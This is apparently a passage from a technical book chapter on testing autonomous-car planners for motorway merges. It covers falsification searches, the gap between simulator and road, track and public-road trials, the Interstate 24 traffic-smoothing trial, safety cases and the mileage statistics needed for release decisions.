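Sadigh's first test used a simulated driver that followed the planner's own model exactly. This was a sensible way to find programming errors, because a planner that fails such a test has something wrong with its optimisation, but it couldn't show that the driver model was right. In the cut-in table, the driver that follows the planner's model leaves the car the 6 m that the planner predicted, but the less responsive, late and hostile drivers all leave less than the 4 m it needs.

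The same circularity can occur when the planner and the traffic use different software. If a team trains both on the same motorway recordings, and those recordings contain few distracted drivers, both will treat distraction as rare. Tuning can also cause it, because a team that adjusts its planner after every failed test will eventually have one that suits the test traffic, including the ways it differs from real traffic.

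A team can reduce the problem by using several traffic models that are wrong in different ways. One could be trained on recordings from another country or source. Another could use the simulated drivers that Siebinga and colleagues built from their coupled simulator, which keep to their plan until the risk of collision passes a threshold. The team should use at least one traffic model only for the final test. A few sessions with people in a driving simulator can then show whether any of these simulated drivers behaves like a real one.

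Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, use the shared model deliberately. Their planner comes with a learned model of how surrounding traffic moves, and they retrain that model so that chosen vehicles try to make the planner fail. The method first picks the most threatening vehicle, then adds a partner if the pair is likely to do more damage. It measures each attacker's contribution by rerunning the scene with that vehicle driving normally and seeing how much the planner's score rises. Suppose the planner scores 2 when the driver behind speeds up while the driver ahead brakes. If the score rises to 9 when the driver behind drives normally, and to 6 when only the driver ahead does, the driver behind contributes 7 points of damage and the driver ahead 4.

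After training against these attackers, the planner performed competitively on both nuPlan and InterPlan, a benchmark of rare and highly interactive scenes. Searching for pairs of attackers is especially useful for merges, where two drivers can close a gap that neither could close alone. But the attackers' paths are built from the same set of small movements as the planner's traffic model. If that set lacks a certain kind of swerve, the search can't produce it and the planner won't have trained against it. The search therefore works best alongside tests with traffic that isn't built from that set.

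### Searching for the response that breaks the plan

Random runs are a poor way to find rare failures. If one merge in 10,000 ends in a crash, 1,000 random runs have less than a 10% chance of including a crash. Falsification is a deliberate search for such failures. In chapter 6 of her thesis, Sadigh uses it to find how wrong the driver model must be before the car's plan fails.

She starts with a bound, $\delta$, on the model's error. For any situation and any actions, the driver's true reward differs from the learned one by less than $\delta$. The true reward can have a completely different form and can include features that the designers never thought of. The search then looks for the driver's action that is worst for the car and still optimal under some reward function within the bound. Sadigh proves that this is equivalent to

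$$\tilde u_H=\arg\min_{u_H} R_R(x_0,u_R^*,u_H)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_H(x_0,u_R^*,u_H)>R_H^*-2\delta$$

Here $u_R^*$ is the car's plan, fixed during the search, and $R_H^*$ is the learned reward of the response the planner predicted.

The factor of two arises because the learned reward can be wrong about both responses. The true reward for what the driver does may be up to $\delta$ higher than the learned reward, and the true reward for the predicted response may be up to $\delta$ lower. The driver could therefore prefer a response whose learned reward is less than $2\delta$ below that of the predicted response. For any such response, Sadigh constructs a reward function that makes it the best choice by adding $\delta$ to its reward and subtracting $\delta$ from the reward for every other response. The computer then only has to search through the driver's actions instead of every possible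 reward function.

In the cut-in example, the planner predicts that the driver will brake at 3 m/s². Braking at $u_H$ instead lowers the driver's reward by $4(u_H-3)^2$. The constraint keeps that loss below $2\delta$, so the driver's braking can differ from the prediction by up to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

| Bound $\delta$ | Weakest braking within the bound | Extra gap after two seconds |
|---|---|---|
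| 0 | 3.0 m/s² | 6.0 m |
| 0.5 | 2.5 m/s² | 5.0 m |
| 2 | 2.0 m/s² | 4.0 m |
| 5.6 | 1.3 m/s² | 2.7 m |

If the car needs 4 m, the plan still works for any error $\delta$ up to 2. That threshold has no meaning outside this example, because $\delta$ is in the units of the reward function. Doubling all the reward weights would double the threshold without changing how anybody drives.

Sadigh applied the search to two simulated cases in which the car's plan was safe if the driver followed the learned model. The plan failed once $\delta$ reached 0.11 in a lane change and 0.025 in an intersection crossing, so the crossing could tolerate less than a quarter as much model error. In the crossing, the human-driven car came closer to the autonomous one when $\delta$ was 0.015, and the two collided when it was 0.05.

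### Estimating the bound

To judge those thresholds, a team needs to know how large the model's error is. Sadigh estimates it by showing a person two trajectories and asking which they prefer. Suppose the learned reward rates trajectory A 0.3 higher than B, but the person prefers B. The model's errors on the two trajectories must then differ by more than 0.3. If the person prefers A, any difference between the errors is too small to reverse the order. The method computes the most likely distribution of errors from many such answers, which takes little longer than sorting them.

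After 100 comparisons, Sadigh chose a bound of $\delta$ = 0.1. With that bound, the lane change passes and the intersection crossing fails. The peer-reviewed version of this work is *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019).

The lane change passes by 0.01, a small margin for an estimate based on 100 answers. The bound also doesn't cover every error. Sadigh reports it with a "confidence level of ε = 0.74", although she has just defined ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence. About a quarter of the differences in error may lie outside the bound if 0.74 is the confidence, or about three quarters if it is the tolerated error. Either share is too large to support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

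Sadigh also acknowledges that the trajectories people prefer in comparisons can differ from how they drive. Somebody who chooses the considerate trajectory on a screen may still look at a phone while driving. The comparisons measure disagreement about what good driving is, not inattention or reaction time, so a team would have to add those separately.

The search can miss the worst response. A larger bound $\delta$ allows every response that a smaller one does, so the worst result should never improve as $\delta$ grows. In the intersection case, the curve has bumps, which Sadigh suspects are local optima. Wherever the worst result found improves as $\delta$ grows, the search must have missed something worse. A search that finds no failure is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Starting the search from many different points helps, as does repeating it with another method.

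Two changes would bring this kind of search closer to the merge claim. The first is to minimise the robustness score of a written requirement, which would direct the search at safety. Sadigh minimises the car's own reward, which also includes things like progress, so the search might find a driver who merely delays the car. The second is to let the car replan during the search, as it would on the road as soon as the driver did something unexpected. Sadigh's search keeps the car's plan fixed, but she notes that her method works with other kinds of planner, so a team could run its complete software inside the search, though each trial would take longer.

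### Hard cases and impossible ones

A search for the worst case often finds situations that no driver could survive. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) deals with this by checking whether any controller could have kept the car safe. Its method looks for starting conditions where staying safe is hard but may still be possible.

Suppose another car cuts in front of the autonomous one at the same speed, 25 m/s, and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The autonomous car also brakes at 8 m/s², but 0.2 seconds later, so it needs a 5 m gap to avoid a collision. A crash after a 6 m gap reveals a fault in the planner, but a crash after a 3 m gap doesn't, because no braking system could have prevented it. The most informative tests therefore use gaps just above 5 m.

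When a planner influences other drivers, the car may itself have caused a situation in which it can't avoid failure. For example, if it drifts into a lane and provokes an aggressive driver into cutting back in front of it, it may be too late to avoid a collision. Before dismissing a failure as unavoidable, the team should rerun the scene from before the car started to influence anyone. The planner is at fault if a more cautious plan would have avoided the danger.

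The number of failures a search finds also isn't a failure rate. Fifty crashes in 100 targeted trials show that the search works well. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the team has to estimate how often each kind of failure would occur in ordinary traffic.

### Where the simulator differs from the road

A simulator can mislead a team in two ways, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call false confidence and false alarms. False confidence occurs when the simulator is easier than the road and hides failures. False alarms are failures that happen only in the simulator, so engineers spend time fixing problems the car doesn't have. For an influencing planner, simulated drivers who yield too readily cause false confidence, and drivers replayed from logs, who never yield, cause false alarms.

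Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components, any of which can be real, simulated or a mixture. Each can distort the merge in its own way:

| Component | What it covers | How it could mislead a merge test |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road and weather | The slip road is always dry and flat |
| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | Drivers react at once and never look at a phone |
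| Perception | Sensors and what they report | The planner receives the exact gap |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position and state | The distance to the end of the slip road is exact |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics | The wheels turn instantly |
| Control hardware and software | The computer and the driving software | Every plan is ready without delay |

Small errors in a simulator can change the result of a test. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds later than in the simulator, a car at 25 m/s travels another 7.5 m before it slows down. A car that began its emergency stop at the last possible moment would then run 7.5 m past the end of the slip road.

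The researchers screened 4,195 publications and analysed the 235 studies that measured the reality gap or tried to reduce it. Of these, 76% tried to reduce it. Almost all reported an evaluation, but only 61 used measures from more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. A study that compares only camera images can show that the simulated ones look more realistic, but not that the car will brake at the same moment in the simulator and on the road, or that a car that passes a test in the simulator would pass the same test on the road.

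The research also concentrates more on perception than on human drivers. By the researchers' classification, 105 of the 235 studies address perception, alone or with another topic, and 36 address how other road users behave. Only 34 report safety outcomes, and just one compares how people drive a real vehicle with how they drive a virtual one. Teams building influencing planners therefore have much less published work to draw on for simulating human drivers than for simulating perception. These publication counts can't show which methods work. The search also left out industrial reports, so companies may have done more than it found.

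A team can change one component of the simulation at a time to see which differences between the simulator and the road matter for its claim. It might add half a second to the drivers' reaction times, then add an error to the measured gap, then delay the brakes. If the failure rate stays below one in 1,000 throughout, the claim doesn't depend on getting those details exactly right. If a 0.2-second delay in the brakes triples the failures, the team needs to measure that delay on the real car. Matched runs on a test track can then show whether the simulator's results hold for a physical vehicle.

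### How drawing another car changed the result

*RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a detail outside the planner, in this case how the simulator draws other vehicles, can matter. Some simulators rebuild a street in three dimensions from a car's camera recordings, so they can draw another vehicle well only from the angles that the cameras recorded. When that vehicle or the tested car moves differently than in the recording, unrecorded surfaces come into view and can look distorted or have pieces missing. RECAST generates the whole vehicle from a single image, including the sides that the cameras didn't record.

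The researchers took nine street scenes recorded by Waymo and removed all the moving traffic except one vehicle. That vehicle cut in front of the tested car, approached it head-on or stood still facing it. Each behavior had two versions, with different distances and motion parameters, which made 54 runs of 16 seconds each. The planner, GTRS-Dense, works from camera images and replanned every half second. The planner, the other vehicle's movements and the boxes for detecting collisions stayed the same however the vehicle was drawn.

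With the original drawings, the planner avoided a collision in 12 of the 54 runs (22.2%). With the RECAST drawings, it avoided one in 34 (63.0%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 26 to 56 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With two other methods of generating a complete vehicle and the same background, the planner avoided a collision in 55.6% and 61.1% of runs. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from drawing the whole vehicle, and very little from anything specific to RECAST.

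An engineer who saw only the original runs might have tried to fix the planner when the problem was badly drawn cars. But the experiment doesn't show that 63.0% is the right figure, because nobody ran the same encounters with real vehicles. The set-up was also small. And because the other vehicle followed a specified path, the runs provide no evidence about how the planner influences other drivers.

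Sadigh's planner receives exact positions in her simulator, so a drawing can't affect it there. In a complete car, perception supplies those positions, so a drawing could affect the planner. In the slip-road merge, the planner predicts that the driver behind will slow by 2 m/s in the first two seconds. If a distorted drawing shifts that vehicle's measured position by half a metre between two readings half a second apart, the measured speed is wrong by 1 m/s, half the predicted slowdown. The car could then treat a driver who is holding their speed as one who has started to yield. To test for this, a team has to run perception and planning together, as well as testing the planner with exact positions.

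### Signs that a result should not be trusted

Before relying on a good score, the team should check that a bad planner would fail the tests. It can do this by deliberately introducing an error, such as tripling the planner's estimate of how strongly drivers respond, and running the tests again. If the number of failures hardly changes, the tests aren't sensitive to the mistake that matters most.

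A low collision rate also means little without a measure of progress. In the RECAST runs, the planner completed only about 17% of the remaining route on average with either set of drawings.

A planner's success is suspect if it depends on manoeuvres that are rare or absent in the recordings used to build the traffic model, because the model's predictions for them are largely guesswork. An influencing planner is likely to find such manoeuvres, since its optimisation favours whatever action produces the largest useful response. If the sharpest cut-in in the recordings left a gap of 8 m and the planner keeps choosing 4 m, its success may come from an error in the traffic model.

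Results should also not depend on simulator details that have nothing to do with driving. Some simulators produce different outcomes when they run the same scene twice, so the team should repeat a sample of runs. It should also halve the time step to see whether the results change. With steps of 0.1 seconds, two cars closing at 10 m/s get a metre closer between collision checks, so the simulator can miss a glancing collision.

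Comparisons between planners need the same scrutiny. If planner A beats planner B in one kind of traffic and loses in another, the ranking depends on how people yield, which the team can't learn from the simulator. The team has to go back to recordings of real drivers, or collect new ones, before choosing a planner.

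## Moving to test tracks and supervised road trials

Simulators cannot show how real drivers yield or how the real car brakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues list six components of a test, and physical testing replaces the simulated ones with real ones a few at a time, so that when a result changes, the team has few possible causes to check. A sensible order is scaled cars, a full-size car among virtual traffic, a closed track, and then public roads with a safety driver at the wheel to take over when the car does something dangerous.

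Before testing starts, the team should write down which results at each stage will stop the programme until it has found and fixed the cause, because after months of preparation it is tempting to dismiss a bad run as a fluke.

| Stage | What becomes real | What stays artificial | Result that should stop the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled cars | Radio and computing delays, position errors | Speed, grip, human reactions | The planner fails when data arrive slightly late or slightly wrong |
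| Full-size car, virtual traffic | Brakes, steering, tyres, on-board computer | Other vehicles and what the sensors detect of them | The car needs more room to stop than the safety filter assumes |
| Closed track | Physical objects in front of the sensors | Dummies that can't react, or drivers who know the script | A case with a wide safety margin in simulation turns unsafe |
| Public road with a safety driver | Other drivers and their reactions | The end of any encounter that the safety driver interrupts | Takeovers or hard braking by others exceed a limit set in advance |

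### Scaled cars and virtual traffic

*A Scaled Smart City for Experimental Validation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2017) describes a 1:24-scale model city for up to 35 small robotic cars. *Demonstration of a Time-Efficient Mobility System Using a Scaled Smart City* (2019) uses a 1:25-scale city to avoid the cost and danger of field tests. Small imperfections matter even at this size. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reviews an experiment that moved driving policies from simulation to scaled cars at a roundabout. The policy trained with random noise in its inputs and commands had 5% shorter travel times than the one trained without it.

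However, a small car can't reproduce both the timing and the braking of a full-size one. At 1:25, the 150 m slip road from earlier sections is 6 m long. At 1 m/s, it still takes 6 seconds to drive, but an emergency stop at 8 m/s² scales down to 0.32 m/s², which puts little strain on the tyres. To brake at the full 8 m/s² over the correct scaled distance, the cars have to drive at 5 m/s. They then cover the slip road in 1.2 seconds, which is too little time for someone driving the other car by remote control to react as they would on a road.

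Driving a full-size car among virtual traffic avoids this problem. In *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022), a real car drove on a closed track while its on-board computer simulated the vehicles and traffic lights around it. Slope and weather made fuel economy differ by 2–3% between the two directions of travel, so the researchers ran every test both ways and averaged the results. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes a set-up in which the real car and the virtual vehicles exchange data by radio and respond to each other.

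At this stage, a team can repeat the most dangerous moments of the merge without endangering another driver. But the track has to allow motorway speeds. The one in the fuel-economy tests had 1.5 km of road and a maximum speed of 17.8 m/s. Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² takes 20 m, about half the distance from 25 m/s. The drivers behind are also still simulated by software unless a person controls one of them, as someone did with a joystick in Leung and colleagues' tests at Stanford.

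Researchers have moved some learned policies straight from a simulator to a real vehicle, but seldom to a full-size one. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) calls such deployment "very limited" for policies built on large pretrained models. The policy in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) avoided the obstacles in every real trial, although its path varied more from side to side than in simulation. The trials used a small vehicle with a top speed of 0.3 m/s in a laboratory corridor. A car at 25 m/s has about 7,000 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as that vehicle at its top speed.

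### From 1,294 simulated crossings to 23 track runs

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested one scenario in simulation and then on a track. A car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates in the road and then walks on. Three numbers define each case: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The researchers built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and simulated 1,294 cases with randomly chosen values. About 2% of the cases were unsafe, which the researchers defined as the centre of the car coming within 2.5 m of the pedestrian.

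The researchers then chose seven cases to run on the track. Two were unsafe in simulation, three were safe but close to unsafe cases, and two were safe with only safe cases nearby. The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving program, and a dummy on a platform that a motor pulled across the road.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
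|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Borderline 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Borderline 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Borderline 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The unsafe result recurred in five of eight runs, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the other 15 runs stayed safe. This is good evidence that simulation can find cases worth testing, since random choice would have produced an unsafe case only about once in 50 tries. But there were too few runs to estimate precisely how often simulated results carry over. Even if the runs were independent, the true recurrence rate could be from 24% to 91%, and up to 32% of runs that should be safe could turn out unsafe.

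The simulated distance alone was also a poor guide. The third borderline case had almost the same distance in simulation as the second safe one, yet it produced a near-collision on the track. Fremont and colleagues had classed it as borderline because small changes in the pedestrian's timing led to unsafe cases, and this sensitivity turned out to matter more than the distance. A team choosing merges for the track should check both the simulated gap and what happens when the rear driver brakes slightly later or slightly less.

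### Why some results did not recur

Some of the mismatch came from the test equipment. The platform couldn't start automatically when the car reached a given point, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Satellite positioning errors could shift the car's starting position. The simulated laser readings were sparser than the real ones, and Apollo ran on different hardware in the car.

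To separate these causes from faults in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings from the track. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 at the worst point, on a measure that counts a metre and a second equally. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope properly. The five repeats also differed from each other despite identical inputs. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

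The recordings were more useful for showing why the car failed. In four of the six unsafe runs, the planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the run that ended in a collision, the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining run, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so the car moved forward. A planner that influences human drivers makes the same kind of mistake when it predicts that a driver will give way and the driver doesn't, and it is much safer to discover this with a dummy than with a person.

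Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, the 3,000 merges needed to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 would take 120 half-days, not counting further setup. Track tests are therefore useful for checking the simulator and finding faults, but not for estimating rare failure rates.

A dummy can't yield, so testing merges requires a trained driver in the car behind. The team can tell this driver to slow down at 1 m/s², hold their speed or close the gap, then check whether the autonomous car completes or abandons the merge as it should. If the driver starts braking even half a second late, the gap after 4.5 seconds is 43 m instead of 45 m, and a merge that should have succeeded falls 2 m short. Recording what the driver did and simulating the run again, as Fremont and colleagues did, would show whether the planner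 or the driver caused the difference. But these tests can't show how many ordinary drivers would brake, because the trained driver is following instructions.

### Fitting a published model to a new car

A team that uses someone else's perception or planning software also has to check whether the software works with their own car's cameras. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Beyond the Benchmark*, using published models and a 51-minute, 13.2 km drive through a city centre by a human driver.

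On a five-camera car, a published detector scored only 0.041 for finding vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when given the correct camera positions and angles. It had been trained on images from cameras mounted lower, with a narrower view and a longer interval between images. The researchers converted the car's images to resemble the training images, corrected for camera height and restored the half-second interval between updates of the detector's memory. The score rose to 0.420 without retraining, but the detector still made many errors.

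The timing fault is especially relevant to merging. In the slip-road merge, a slowdown of 2 m/s shows that the driver behind is yielding. At ten updates a second, another detector assigned parked vehicles a typical speed of 0.41 m/s. When the researchers deliberately gave it images half a second apart with time stamps 0.1 seconds apart, the false speed rose to 1.90 m/s, nearly as large as that slowdown.

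The planner failed in a less obvious way. Further training raised its open-loop score but made it worse in closed-loop tests:

| Version of the planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Trained on the local human driving | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then trained to score well over each whole plan | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
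| Trained instead, after the local driving, on what the car would carry out | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The car carries out only the first half second or so of each plan before replanning. After the planner was trained on whole plans, that first part was 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. This hardly affected the plan's score, but it happened again with every new plan. Unchecked, seven plans in a row would add nearly 5 m/s in about four seconds. The best-performing version learned from the speeds and positions its own plans would have led to, with a penalty for speed changes outside the range of human driving.

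Any planner that replans as it drives can have this fault. A planner that influences human drivers might give a good score to a plan with a sharp cut-in followed by gentle driving, then replace the gentle part before the car reaches it.

The closed-loop figures come from 90 four-second events in computer-generated video, with other road users following recorded paths. Half the events were ones where the published planner had failed in open-loop tests, which exaggerates the improvement over it. The fall in collisions from 4.4% to 1.9% could also be due to chance, since there were only four collisions in 90 runs and about five in 270. On real roads, Zhu and colleagues measured the human drive and how well the detectors found vehicles in recordings from three camera set-ups. They ran the corrected detector in their car's software but did not report any autonomous driving, so the results show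 how to prepare a car for a road trial but not how it would perform in one.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES used Interstate 24, a public motorway near Nashville, to test car controllers designed to change the flow of human traffic. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest field test, as of 2023, of automated vehicles designed to smooth traffic. According to INFORMS (2023), 100 cars with these controllers joined the morning commute over five days.

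They targeted stop-and-go waves, which begin when one driver brakes slightly and each driver behind brakes a little harder. A car that keeps a steady speed through the wave spares the drivers behind it from braking and accelerating, which saves fuel.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the team trained the controllers on 8.8 hours of recorded driving from the same motorway. In the simulator, a recorded driver led the line, followed by a controlled car and then by simulated human drivers. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives 24 simulated drivers as a typical set-up. Log replay is reasonable for the leader, because drivers respond mainly to what is in front of them. The controlled car affects the drivers behind it, and the simulator represented them with a formula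 that does react.

The simulator had only one lane, however. If traffic alternates between 20 seconds at 15 m/s and 20 seconds at 5 m/s, a controlled car that holds 10 m/s lets the gap ahead grow by 100 m before it closes again. On a real motorway, drivers from the next lane will move into such a gap, and a one-lane simulator can't show how much of the benefit this removes.

Before the trial, the team compared 12 vehicle controllers in simulation, each combined with two ways of setting target speeds. The simulations covered stop-and-go waves, a bottleneck and free-flowing traffic. The team measured average speed and the number of vehicles getting through as well as fuel economy, which kept it from choosing a controller that saved fuel just by slowing traffic.

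The main safeguard was to give the learned controller very little control over the car. On 97 of the cars, it could only change the speed and gap settings of the factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which still did the braking. The speed setting had to be between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's recent average speed. Because of the 20 mph minimum, the controller could hold the car back in 10 mph traffic only by setting a longer gap.

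This arrangement also let Lee and colleagues use test data less than 24 hours old to choose the next controller. A team testing merges should be much more careful about such late changes, because its safety filter would be newer than a factory cruise control and a different planner could put the car in situations the track tests never covered.

### How much fuel did the trial save?

BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), which summarizes a Berkeley blog post, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. This second-hand figure is an estimate. Roadside cameras tracked the traffic, 276 of them along 4.2 miles according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025). Energy models then converted the recorded movements into fuel use, as the team explains in AutoVision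 News' *AI-Equipped Vehicles Could Help Smooth Traffic Congestion According to Recent Study*. Lee and colleagues found their simplified models accurate to within 4% on flat roads, but they compared them with a more detailed simulation rather than with measured fuel use.

It is also hard to know how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the controlled cars. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the camera system was completed in October 2022, so the system could have recorded only a few weeks of traffic before the trial. If fuel use per mile normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%, comparing five trial days with five ordinary ones would give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, as large as the lower end of the reported saving. Comparing vehicles near the controlled cars with others on the same day avoids that problem, but the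 two groups may have been in different lanes or different parts of a wave.

The consortium's documents give different figures for the share of vehicles that were controlled. Its final report to the US Department of Energy, *CIRCLES*, gives a local share "upwards of 2%", while Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page says about 5%. The share affects how large the saving would be across all traffic. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) says that one controlled car could influence up to 20 others. At 5%, that would cover practically every vehicle, but at 2% it would cover about 20 in every 50, so a saving of 15–20% among them would be 6–8% overall.

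### Smoothing traffic and negotiating with one driver

The trial shows that a controller trained in simulation can run on a busy motorway under tight limits. It provides much less evidence about merging, because a traffic-smoothing car doesn't need any particular driver to cooperate. It saves a little less fuel if the driver behind gets impatient and overtakes, whereas a merging car has a few seconds to find another way out if the driver behind refuses to yield.

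The two tasks also need different measurements. Smoothing succeeds if it works on average over thousands of vehicles, so even a crude driver model may be good enough. A merge depends on how one driver responds, and a good average result can still include cases where a distracted driver doesn't brake. The fuel saving on Interstate 24 is therefore not evidence that a team's driver model is ready for merges.

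### What a safety driver can and cannot show

On a public road, the driver behind is an ordinary motorist, but the safety driver may intervene before that motorist's response is clear. In the slip-road merge, the car has to begin an emergency stop by 4.4 seconds. If the safety driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and brake, they have to decide by 2.9 seconds. A motorist who yields as predicted doesn't open the full gap until about 4.5 seconds, so a careful safety driver will sometimes interrupt merges that would have worked.

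Suppose a trial includes 1,000 merges. In 960 of them, nobody behind has to brake harder than 3 m/s², and in the other 40 the safety driver takes over. The true failure rate could be anything from zero to 4%, which is too wide a range to test a claim of one in 1,000. Leaving out the 40 takeovers would be the worst choice, because they are probably the most dangerous encounters. The team can count them all as failures, or simulate each one from the moment of the takeover with several driver models and report the range of results. Because the simulations depend on the models that the trial was supposed to check, the team should also publish the count that treats every takeover as a failure.

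Telling the safety driver to wait longer before taking over would produce clearer results, but it would put nearby drivers at more risk. The safety driver has been trained for that risk and has accepted it, but nobody can ask everyone on a motorway for consent. A planner that just met its limit of one hard-braking incident per 1,000 merges could be expected to make about three other drivers brake hard in a trial of 3,000 merges. Finding out whether a driver would eventually have yielded is not a good enough reason to delay a takeover.

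A team can reduce the problem by starting its public-road trials with its own car and driver behind the autonomous car. That driver has agreed to take part, and can be a volunteer who doesn't know when a merge is coming. The safety driver can then let more merges finish, if the following car also keeps other traffic at a safe distance. Volunteers will still know they are in an experiment, so they may pay more attention than usual. For merges in front of strangers, the limits on probing and braking still apply, and the team should let someone outside the team stop the trial.

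## Deciding on release and watching the cars afterwards

Before a team removes the safety driver, it has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The proofs, simulations and road trials all leave gaps, so the team has to argue in its safety case that the combined evidence is enough.

### A safety case for one claim

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to new United Nations rules, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Take the claim that merging in front of a human driver does not create unreasonable risk. The team first states where the claim applies, which engineers call the operational design domain. Here it can use the same slip roads and traffic speeds as in its simulation claim. It then splits the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute:

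| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one merge in 1,000 makes the driver behind brake harder than 3 m/s² | Simulation with several traffic models, weighted by how common each type of driver is, plus the road trial | Distracted drivers are more common than the team assumed |
| The driver model predicts yielding accurately enough | Recorded cut-ins that the team did not use to build the model, including abandoned ones | People treat autonomous cars differently from other cars |
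| If the driver doesn't yield, the car can still stop or return to its lane | The safety filter's proof, plus braking and steering measured on a track | Worn tyres, or a vehicle the sensors missed |
| The tests would have exposed a bad planner | The same tests with deliberate faults added | The team tuned the planner on its final tests |

The argument connects this evidence to the main claim. Suppose one driver in five doesn't respond as predicted, the car withdraws too late in one in 1,000 of those merges, and one in ten late withdrawals ends in a collision. The collision rate would then be 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 50,000 merges. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each merge twice a day would have a collision about every eight days.

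To judge whether that is reasonable, the team needs to know how often human drivers collide in the same kind of merge, and which of the three numbers is least certain. The one in 1,000 is the least certain here because it comes mostly from simulation. If the true figure is one in 100, the fleet has more than one collision a day. The failures may also be linked, since low sun can blind the car's rear camera and the driver behind at the same time.

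The people who write a safety case usually want to release the car, so somebody else should check the safety case. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told the national road-safety regulator that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent evaluation. A reviewer of the merge claim should be able to choose and run new test cases, because the team has already seen the results of its own.

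### How many miles without a death?

It might seem simpler to let the cars drive and count the deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out what this would take in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate $\lambda$ as human drivers, the probability that it drives $m$ miles without a death is

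$$P(\text{no deaths})=e^{-\lambda m}$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this probability must be 5% or less. The required distance is therefore

$$m=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would take two and a half years to cover that distance. One death during the driving would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million.

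Even a good fleet could easily fail this test:

| The fleet's true death rate | Chance of driving 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| One tenth of the human rate | 74% |

So a death before 275 million miles doesn't show that the fleet is worse than human drivers. The team also can't use this test to decide on release, because the cars would have to drive most of those miles on public roads first. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, road testing exposes other road users to the failures it is meant to find.

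The calculation also depends on the human baseline. The national death rate includes drunk drivers, old cars and rural roads, so it is a poor comparison for a robotaxi service in a city. If the rate on comparable roads is half that, the fleet needs 550 million miles.

The test is even less useful for the merge claim. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, on average. If one death in 50 involves a merge, only 0.06 of those deaths would be merging deaths, so a fleet could merge far more dangerously than people do and still finish the test without a merging death. Testing merging deaths alone would take 50 times the distance, or almost 14 billion miles.

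### What more frequent events can tell us

Hard braking and near misses are much more common than deaths, so a team can measure their rates sooner. If each of the fleet's 3,000 cars merged twice a day, it would take half a day to make the 3,000 merges needed to test the one-in-1,000 braking claim.

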